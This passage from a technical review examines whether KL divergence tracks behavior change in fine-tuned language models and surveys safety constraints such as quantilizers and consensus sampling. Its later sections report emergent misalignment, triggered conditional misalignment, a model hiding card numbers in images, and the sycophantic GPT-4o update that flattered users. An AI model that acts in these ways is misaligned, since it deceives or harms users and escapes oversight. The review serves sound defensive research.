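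In the summarization runs, the reward model's accuracy depended on where the policy had moved as well as how far. As the KL grew, accuracy fell toward 50% (chance) under ordinary training but stayed around 60% with the new method, which had higher accuracy at every KL. The policy trained with the new method had a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training with the same KL penalty. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either method.

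The true reward in the ordinary runs peaked at around 100 nats, ten times the figure OpenAI reported for its own RL runs, so a KL budget that is safe in one setup may not suit another. Ono and colleagues also found that their method could not replace the KL penalty. When they cut the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with both methods.

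## Whether measured divergence tracks measured behavior change

The constructions in the last two sections prove that behavior can change a lot even when the KL is small, but not that this happens in ordinary training. In experiments that measure both, models with a larger KL from their starting point have usually lost more of their old abilities within a single task, but the same KL can accompany very different changes across tasks or prompts.

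### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The most favorable evidence comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns a new one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured KL(base‖new) on the new task's prompts and compared it with the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

Their most thorough test used a small image classifier, first trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, any answer with the same parity (even or odd) as the true digit counted as correct, so many different policies could score perfectly. They then continued training on digits alone, using either RL or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, and recorded how far accuracy on clothing fell. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, the same quadratic curve in the KL divergence fitted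 both RL and SFT, and explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting.

| Measure of change in the image task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖new) | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖base) | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| Distance between internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Distance between parameters | 0.34–0.58 |

A correlation like this could arise because longer or more aggressive training increases both KL and forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least KL. For each image, these are the base model's probabilities for the correct digits, rescaled to sum to one. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy, so reducing KL appears to reduce forgetting.

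The image task also has a result about successive policies. Updates with a larger KL on digits tended to point more in the direction that increases errors on clothing. (The policy churn described earlier, which *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) calls closely related to forgetting, is another case of single updates changing behavior widely.)

The fit was weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged even without a KL penalty, whereas SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing much more.

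Their explanation is that RL reweights responses the model already produces, while SFT pulls the model toward responses from another source. They prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under idealized conditions, RL converges to the policy with the smallest KL(new‖base) among those that always answer correctly. Real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

None of this explains why KL on a *new* task should predict losses on old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it, and the guarantees from earlier sections do not imply it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward lost on an old task, but the bound uses the KL on the old task's own text. The paper concludes that a penalty on the new task's data can prevent forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old. The link between KL on the new task and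 forgetting is therefore an empirical regularity, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) lists it as an assumption in its analysis of forgetting.

### The same KL with different amounts of forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but KL was a much poorer predictor of the amount of forgetting. They trained each model on one of three tasks, using one of three methods: SFT on answers from a larger model, SFT on the model's own correct answers ("self-SFT"), or GRPO. Each cell below gives KL(base‖new) on the training task, then the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

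| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, self-SFT | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, self-SFT | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

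The correlation between KL and forgetting across these 18 runs is 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27. Part of the gap from Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71 comes from their fitting a curve, which always fits at least as well as a straight line. Chen and colleagues also had few runs, and estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

The larger problem appears to be the pooling of tasks on which KL has very different scales. For instruction following, ranking the six runs by KL gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting. But GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 on the puzzles with no loss elsewhere, while self-SFT moved Qwen by only 3.0 on general knowledge, and Qwen lost 14 points. Taking the logarithm of the KL, which shrinks the differences in scale, raises the correlation only to 0.62. The image experiment did not have this problem because it used one network, one new task and one old task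 throughout. A developer could therefore use KL to compare several runs on one task, but would need past runs on that task to know what a particular value means.

The self-SFT results appear to conflict with the theory. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, keeping only a model's correct answers yields the perfect policy closest to the original model. Yet self-SFT on general knowledge caused more forgetting in Llama than SFT on another model's answers did. The theory concerns the full distribution of correct answers, and two passes over at most five samples per prompt probably taught the model those particular samples instead. When Chen and colleagues generated new samples before each pass, there was little or no forgetting.

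GRPO caused about as much forgetting with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 as with no penalty, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL protects old abilities mainly by training on the model's current outputs. In a simulation with simple distributions, RL also began to cause forgetting once the new behavior was far enough from anything the policy already did.

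Both studies measure forgetting as an average over benchmarks. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety prompts, but an average can hide a large loss on a single benchmark.

### A few tokens carry most of the change

Divergence is also unevenly spread within responses. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RL to solve mathematics problems. One, SimpleRL, was trained with a fairly restrictive form of GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and clips increases in probability less tightly. At each token of the trained model's responses, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models, which averages the KLs from each model's distribution to their midpoint and can't exceed 0.69 nats.

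The divergence between the base and trained models was close to zero at more than 98% of tokens for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, whereas SFT changed many more tokens. For the two RL models, the divergence was highest, on average, near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end. Even where the base and trained models differed substantially, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and 80% for DAPO.

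To find out how much these few tokens mattered, the researchers generated the response with one model but took the next token from the other wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Main model | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
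| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to produce or remove SimpleRL's entire gain. Most replacements were reasonable alternatives that a human reader might consider interchangeable with the originals, but each one changed what the model wrote next. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was decisive.

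A small average divergence per token does not rule out a large change in behavior, such as the threefold improvement in these results. If the answers are ordinary samples, then by the data-processing inequality, raising accuracy from 8.2% to 25.5% requires a sequence-level KL(new‖base) of at least 0.13 nats. Over a response of roughly 1,000 tokens, that minimum is only about 0.0001 nats per token, though the real figure is surely higher.

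*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training is similarly concentrated, mainly changing the probabilities of the first few tokens, which decide whether a response opens as a refusal. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes this as using most of the KL budget on the opening of the response. If the response opens without a refusal, the model's policy for the remaining tokens is close to that of a model without safety training.

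*SafeCOMM* (2025) found that, on harmful prompts, language models further trained on telecommunications text differed from their original, unaligned base models for a few tokens and then quickly converged toward them. The models could therefore begin by refusing and then comply. A small KL divergence from the base model was a bad sign here because the base model was unsafe.

A large drop in refusals can also be hard to see in a per-token average. Suppose a model used to open with a refusal 99% of the time and now does so half the time, with no other change. KL(new‖old) is 1.6 nats, all of it at the first token, but averaged over a 500-token response it is 0.003 nats per token.

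### What counts as a large KL

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides reference points from 1,018 language models and from checkpoints saved during the training of the Pythia models. It compares the probabilities that pairs of models gave to 10,000 passages of existing text, averaging 972 bytes each. The results are in bits per byte, and the last column converts them to nats per passage.

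| Comparison | Bits per byte | Nats per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 | 7–34 |
| Same small model trained from different random seeds | About 0.1 | About 67 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 | 270 |
| Before and after rounding parameters to 8 bits (median) | 0.44 | 297 |
| Before and after rounding parameters to 4 bits (median) | 0.49 | 330 |
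| Random pairs within a model family (median) | 0.95 | 640 |
| Random pairs from all families (median) | 2.2 | 1,480 |

Every value in the last column is far above 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much two models' behavior can differ. The values are not directly comparable to the KLs in RL runs, because the models did not write the passages. The method also estimates KL from how much the difference between two models' log probabilities varies across passages, and this approximation is most accurate when the models are similar.

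Rounding a model's parameters to save memory changed its probabilities about as much as fine-tuning typically did, although the two comparisons used different sets of models. People usually round parameters hoping to keep the same behavior and fine-tune to change it, but the size of the KL divergence is not enough to tell them apart.

The late Pythia checkpoints are an exception to the steady drift described earlier. Late in training, the KL from a chosen checkpoint grew roughly as the number of further steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on model size. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the KL by only 1.4 to 2.1, while the squared distance between the parameters grew about tenfold. In the RL runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, ten times as many steps would have multiplied the KL by about a hundred. Whether small steps accumulate depends on the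 kind of training, so it has to be measured.

### Emergent misalignment under a KL penalty

Most of the changes measured so far have been in ability. Emergent misalignment is a more safety-relevant test because it involves a large change in behavior on inputs far from the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it behave badly in general, for instance by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

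In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,400 subtly harmful examples from one of four domains. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, kept the model close to the original on those same examples. A language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain.

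| Training domain | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | With penalty | Misaligned in the domain, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every domain, though each figure comes from a single run. No theorem guarantees a reduction this large, because the penalty was never computed on the model's responses to general questions. The model also learned between 31% and 62% less of the behavior in the training data, which may account for some of the protection. Mixing in a small amount of carefully chosen harmless data reduced general misalignment at least as much without this loss.

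Soligo, Turner and colleagues applied a KL penalty to prompts from *other* domains instead. The model could then learn the narrow bad behavior while its general behavior stayed in place, as we would hope from a penalty that covers the inputs of concern. But according to Kaczér and colleagues, a little further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to become general. Soligo and colleagues explain this by arguing that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and needs a smaller change to the parameters. A low KL on other domains at one point in training was therefore no evidence that it would stay low in the next round.

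KL penalties can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings, a Faroese reading test, and ordinary grade-school mathematics.

| Harmless task | Before training | Trained, no penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, swapped symbols (three levels) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
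| Faroese reading | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics, trained with RL | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The original model almost never gives the correct answers when symbols are swapped, so the penalty prevented any learning. The penalty did no harm on Faroese and may have helped. The difference is probably that swapped symbols contradict something the model already does confidently, while Faroese mostly adds to what it knows.

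Other findings limit what we can conclude from these experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on minor features of the training data. In one case, response length accounted for most of the effect when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Misalignment also varies widely between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness scores from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. The model's internal activations on each question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of this variation, so the effect on a given input depends partly on how the original model represented it.

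A model can also pass a test of general questions and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training to misbehave. With all three, the models could look normal on standard tests but behaved as badly as untreated ones when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and the triggers were hard to predict. The paper did not test KL penalties, but a penalty on the training examples does not rule out the same outcome, because an average KL gives little weight to rare inputs such as triggered prompts.

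### Divergence on harmful prompts

The most direct evidence would come from studies that compare one pair of models and report the average KL on ordinary prompts, the KL on harmful or unusual prompts, and both models' behavior on each set. Very few published studies seem to do this. Most studies that measure KL on harmful prompts do so to illustrate how a particular method works.

*SAVeR²* (2026) comes close to testing whether measured divergence tracks behavior change. It trained reasoning models to be safer and measured the KL from the base model at each token position. The KL was high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. The earlier calculation about rare inputs allows this kind of concentrated change, which here was deliberate and beneficial.

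The same thing can happen by accident. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless training examples by how likely they were to damage safety, then fine-tuned one model on the 1,000 riskiest and another on the 1,000 least risky. On harmful prompts, the model trained on the least risky examples stayed very close to the original. Fine-tuning could produce harmful responses in several categories even though nothing in the training data was explicitly malicious. KL on harmful prompts therefore seems to be a useful measure of the damage, but a developer has to choose those prompts in advance. Even then, Entesari and Fazlyab proved that an average over the prompts can hide a serious change on some of them.

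*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) indirectly supports a link between divergence and safety. It compared fine-tuning a model on two sets of answers to the same general instructions: new answers and the model's own, which should require little change in its policy. Fine-tuning on its own answers made the model slightly safer at first and slightly less safe after more training, but the damage was much smaller than with new answers.

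### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later.

OpenAI reported that its routine tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release were specifically for sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

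People encountered the increased flattery in ordinary conversations, not only on rare inputs. The divergence between the two versions would have reflected this change without a dedicated test, but it would also have reflected harmless changes in tone and length, and it would not have identified flattery as the cause. OpenAI's public accounts gave no KL or other divergence between the versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was unusually large compared with earlier updates.

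## Constraints that limit rare behavior

An average KL can stay small while a rare output, or the response to a rare input, changes completely. Limiting such changes takes a different kind of constraint, and the simplest is a cap on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that for every prompt, no response y becomes more than M times likelier than under the reference model:

new(y) ≤ M × reference(y)

Summing this over all the responses in an event E gives new(E) ≤ M × reference(E), so no event becomes more than M times as likely either. Best-of-n sampling limits rare outputs in this way, with M = n. If M is 100, a one-in-a-million output rises to at most one in 10,000, whereas a KL limit of 0.1 nats lets it reach 1.2%.

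A cap on the probability ratio rules out a large increase in a response's probability even on a rare prompt, which a limit on an average does not. Caps on successive updates multiply, so 100 updates with a cap of 1.01 each give a cap of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 for the whole run. But the cap has to apply to whole responses, because even if every token's ratio stayed below 1.2, a 1,000-token response could become about 10⁷⁹ times more likely.

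A cap of M on the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's limits only increases. With M = 2, a behavior that the reference shows half the time can disappear. The cap protects a behavior such as refusal only where the alternatives are already rare. If the reference complies with a request about poison one time in a million, M = 100 keeps the new policy's refusal rate at 99.99% or higher. If the reference complies one time in ten, M = 10 allows the new policy to comply every time.

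### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, summarizes the method in *New paper* (2015). A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%. This distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

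A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action in the top 10% ten times as likely as the reference does and never takes any other action, so the cap is 10. The expected value of any cost that is never negative, including costs the designers have not thought of, is therefore at most ten times the reference's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Quantilization is also the best policy under such a cap, because it gives the highest-scoring actions all the probability the cap allows.

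A close approximation of a quantilizer is easy to build for a single response from a language model, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The model writes 1,000 responses, a reward model scores them, and the system picks one of the top 100 at random. The expected number of copies of any response among the 1,000 is 1,000 times its probability, and the system picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/100. The system therefore outputs any response with at most 10 times its original probability, so the cap of 10 holds exactly.

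According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the cap applies to each choice separately, so the allowed increases in probability multiply. If a system chooses between buying and selling once a minute, and its reference does each half the time, the system can at most double the probability of either choice. After 20 minutes, it can have made one particular sequence of choices about a million times more likely. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because ten times the reference's expected harm may then be very large.

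### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used the same kind of cap to limit copying. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to that work in training. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every work, its output distribution is within k bits of the safe model's. With the strictest choice of divergence, this means that

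P(output resembles the work) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model's output resembles the work)

A model that never saw a long passage is extremely unlikely to reproduce it by accident. Suppose this safe model does so with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the capped model can be at most 2ᵏ times as likely to do so. If k is 20, the capped model reproduces the passage with a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰. That factor of about a million would place no limit on an event that the safe model produces once in a thousand times, but it still keeps reproduction of the passage extremely unlikely.

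Vyas and colleagues also give a version for KL, with the extra assumption that the log ratio between the two models stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of its average, except with probability δ. The bound is then 2^((1+ε)k) times the safe model's probability, plus δ. In the earlier example, where 0.082 nats of KL raised a one-in-a-million output to 1%, the exceptional cases are the responses that contain that output. So δ is 1%, which makes the bound at least 1%, and it doesn't rule out the increase.

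To build such a model, the method splits the training data so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For any given work, at least one of the two models was not trained on it, so a combined model that favors outputs to which both assign high probability is unlikely to copy it. In a demonstration with small pictures, each model memorized one of two duplicated images and did not generate the other.

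The guarantee compares the model with a safe model on the same prompt, which limits what it covers. If a user pastes a text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will comply too, so the guarantee does not rule out the copy. Vyas and colleagues consider this correct because a word processor does the same. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves a more serious gap, which is that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition makes no guarantee for a user who sends many prompts, or for a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

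### Consensus sampling

Quantilizers and near access-freeness both need a reference that someone has identified as safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) weaken this requirement in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They use several models and assume that at least s of them are safe on the given prompt, but they don't need to know which.

1. The system picks a model at random and samples a response from it.
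2. It computes the probability that every model gives to that response.
3. It returns the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all of them.
4. If it rejects the response, it starts again. After R rejections it gives no answer.

In each round, the probability of returning a given response is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, even if we don't know which those are. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models. Suppose that two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk and the third always gives unsafe answers. With s = 2 and R = 10, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most 1 in 100,000.

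Kalai and colleagues prove that the untrusted models can still influence which of R samples from the safe models is returned, or whether none is, but nothing more. A response can therefore leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, but the leaks add up over repeated requests. At R = 3, each response can leak up to 2 bits, so 34 responses might reveal a 67-bit number.

One test of consensus sampling used an image model and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image, which a decoder could always recover. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The theoretical predictions for these sources were 50% and about 6%. The test was easy because the third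 source gave its own images a probability of 1 and the ordinary model gave them a probability near zero.

The main drawback is that some prompts go unanswered. If the two safe models in a group of three overlap by at least 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, so getting it below 1% could take 44 rounds. For long text, the overlap between two harmless models can be exponentially small because they phrase things differently. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to suit short, constrained answers better, and to work better against a backdoor in one model than against jailbreaks that succeed on many.

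*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers after a limited number of rejections and drops models it identifies as unsafe for a task. But Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z, where Z is the chance that a single round of consensus sampling returns an answer. This lower bound is large when the models rarely agree.

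### Useful outputs under a cap

A cap limits good outputs as well as harmful ones. If the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 100 keeps the success rate to at most one in 10,000, however strongly training rewards the solution. For skills the reference already has, the cap may restrict improvement only slightly. The improvement on graph-coloring problems from 12% to 96%, described earlier, is compatible with a cap of 8.

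A new skill may require a large cap M, but a large cap protects only against outputs that are extremely rare under the reference. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard a uniquely good answer if only one model gives it, because that model could be malicious.

### Constraints on chosen safety prompts

Developers can also choose the prompts they care about and limit how much the responses to those prompts change. Entesari and Fazlyab, whose proof that averages hide extremes appeared earlier, built a fine-tuning method on this idea. Each safety example pairs a prompt with a desired response. Training may lower the log probability of that response by more than τ on at most a share α of the examples:

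share of examples with ln reference(response) − ln new(response) > τ is at most α

Mathematicians call this a chance constraint. Counting violations gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. The method therefore replaces the count with a ramp that is never smaller:

max(1 + β × (fall − τ), 0)

The experiments used τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, the ramp reduces to ten times the fall in log probability, or zero if it rose. The constraint therefore still limits an average, requiring the mean fall to be at most 0.005 nats. But because rises count as zero, improvements on some prompts can't offset damage on others. By Markov's inequality, the log probability can fall by more than 0.1 nats on at most 5% of the examples.

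To enforce the constraint, the method corrects the gradient at each step. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and g the average ramp minus α, so that the constraint holds when g is at most zero. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters along −∇L. The method moves them along

−∇L − λ∇g, where λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

If the ordinary step is acceptable, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, λ gives the smallest correction that makes the step acceptable. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so each step should, to a first approximation, end with the constraint satisfied. That guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but training uses estimates from small batches.

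They tested the method on two Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses to produce the "aligned" reference. Then they fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

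The comparison covered plain fine-tuning and seven defenses. Vaccine and Booster prepare the model during alignment. Lisa, SafeGrad, AsFT and SaLoRA change the fine-tuning, and SafeLoRA edits the finished update. A classifier then evaluated each model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful responses, then task accuracy.

| Model and task | Aligned reference | Plain fine-tuning | Chance-constrained | SafeLoRA | AsFT |
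|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0; 94.0 | 54.6; 97.3 | 34.0; 95.7 | 36.3; 95.2 | 37.1; 95.2 |
| Qwen 4B, AG News | 35.0; 89.0 | 54.5; 89.0 | 34.0; 92.7 | 35.8; 89.8 | 37.4; 90.7 |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0; 17.0 | 63.7; 63.3 | 36.0; 26.7 | 35.8; 13.5 | 34.8; 13.8 |
| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6; 98.0 | 67.0; 98.0 | 53.9; 95.7 | 53.1; 96.7 | 52.9; 97.2 |
| Qwen 9B, AG News | 54.6; 85.5 | 67.2; 90.3 | 53.6; 90.2 | 50.9; 88.5 | 54.7; 89.2 |
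| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6; 25.0 | 68.1; 30.0 | 54.8; 32.5 | 50.1; 25.8 | 52.9; 23.5 |
| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6; 83.0 | 91.0; 99.5 | 77.6; 98.5 | 79.4; 87.8 | 80.0; 98.2 |
| Llama 8B, AG News | 78.6; 85.0 | 91.5; 98.0 | 78.5; 92.8 | 79.0; 91.0 | 80.1; 89.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6; 17.5 | 89.4; 35.5 | 79.4; 26.8 | 77.8; 17.3 | 79.6; 20.5 |

Chance-constrained training kept harm within about a point of the aligned reference in every row, as the constraint requires. The other five defenses all had higher harm rates, though not in every row. Chance-constrained training had the lowest rate in only four of the nine, and on the larger Qwen model SafeLoRA was safer on all three tasks. SafeLoRA also did better there on the most harmful tenth of responses, although a chance constraint is meant to control the extremes. Chance-constrained training had its clearest advantage on GSM8K, where its models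 learned more mathematics than those trained with SafeLoRA or AsFT.

The safety constraint did limit learning. On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model reached 63.3% with plain fine-tuning and 26.7% with the constraint. The larger one reached 59.7% with Booster, at a harm rate of 61.9%. The constraint's protection depended little on the share of harmful examples in the training data. When that share rose from 5% to 50% of the SST-2 data, the smaller model's harm rate rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning.

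The reference models were a weakness because alignment had already raised their harm rates, from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. The constraint then preserved those higher rates.

The constraint also leaves much uncovered, even on the chosen prompts. An average fall of 0.005 nats over 5,000 examples is a total of 25 nats, all of which could come from a single prompt. The constraint also covers only one written response per prompt. A 50-word refusal may have a probability of one in a billion under both models, and keeping it there barely constrains the rest of the distribution. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses with a reward model instead. Their present method roughly doubles the time per training step.

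Prompts outside the safety set are protected only by what carries over from similar prompts in it. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that different updates put safety behavior at risk on different examples, so a fixed set can miss the ones that matter for a given task. Their method reselects examples at each pass through the data. It selects safety examples that the model handles poorly and whose gradients oppose the task's, and it drops task examples that conflict with those safety examples. On one of their two datasets, its average safety score was at least 5.1 points higher than the best competing method's. The method can still choose only from examples that the developers have collected.

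### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a method for correcting overconfident imitators. It needs no list of prompts. A pessimistic imitator considers only the programs that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, instead of averaging the predictions of all possible programs.

Suppose two descriptions of a person are still plausible. Under one, the person complies with a certain request 10% of the time, and under the other, the person always refuses. The pessimistic imitator gives compliance a probability of 0 and refusal a probability of 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks a human for help.

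The method ranks the programs by their current weight and counts a program as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that program and all those ranked above it. If the program that describes the person correctly has starting weight w, and α is less than δw, that program stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

While it stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Replacing the person's probabilities with smaller ones can only increase the log ratios, so

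KL(policy‖imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖person)

Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. This solves the problem in the coin example from the first section. Such a policy assigns zero probability to any action the person would never take. The constraint is weaker for actions the person takes very rarely, because a policy can make them much more common and still stay within the budget.

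Asking for help takes up human time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests must become rare, though possibly slowly. For example, a probability that falls as t^(−0.34) meets this condition and is still 0.9% at the millionth step, after roughly 14,000 requests.

Nobody can build this imitator yet. The theory requires considering every possible program, which no computer can do. A program of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and keeping it in the set requires an α at least that small, which also keeps an immense number of wrong programs. A trained language model provides one set of predictions, but the imitator needs a collection of all the plausible ones. Several models trained separately might stand in for that collection, but the theorem fails if they all share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues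 are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

### Preparing for later updates

The methods so far limit how a policy differs from a reference. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy whose good behavior should survive later changes. They maximize the lowest reward among all policies within a KL divergence of ρ from the trained one.

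The worst policy has a familiar form. It multiplies each response's probability by exp(−r/λ), which is the RLHF optimum with the reward reversed. For a fixed λ, training then maximizes

−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

averaged over prompts, along with the usual penalty toward a reference model. This formula gives extra weight to low rewards. With λ = 0.2, a policy that always earns 0.9 scores 0.9. A policy that earns 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest has a higher average, 0.95, but scores only 0.57. When λ is very large, the method becomes GRPO.

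Sabbaghi and colleagues trained GRPO and robust versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, then fine-tuned them to write code. Before the coding stage, all versions scored about 73% on a mathematics test. Afterward, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the best robust version 64.5%, although their coding scores were almost the same (62.5% and 62.4%). In safety experiments with two other models, the robust versions refused more harmful requests than the GRPO versions after fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics, and both learned the mathematics about equally well.

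These results lack the guarantee that the objective seems to offer. Its KL limit is an average over prompts, so a later update could still concentrate its change on a few of them. The size of the limit is also unclear. The derivation measures the limit, ρ, over whole responses, but Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ using KLs of 0.02 to 0.3 nats *per token*. By their approximate formula, the λ of 0.2 in the safety experiments corresponds to about 0.06 nats for a whole response, far less than the KL of the fine-tuning they tested. The benefit has therefore been shown only experimentally, for ordinary fine-tuning, and a developer would have to test it again for other kinds.

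### What testing can confirm

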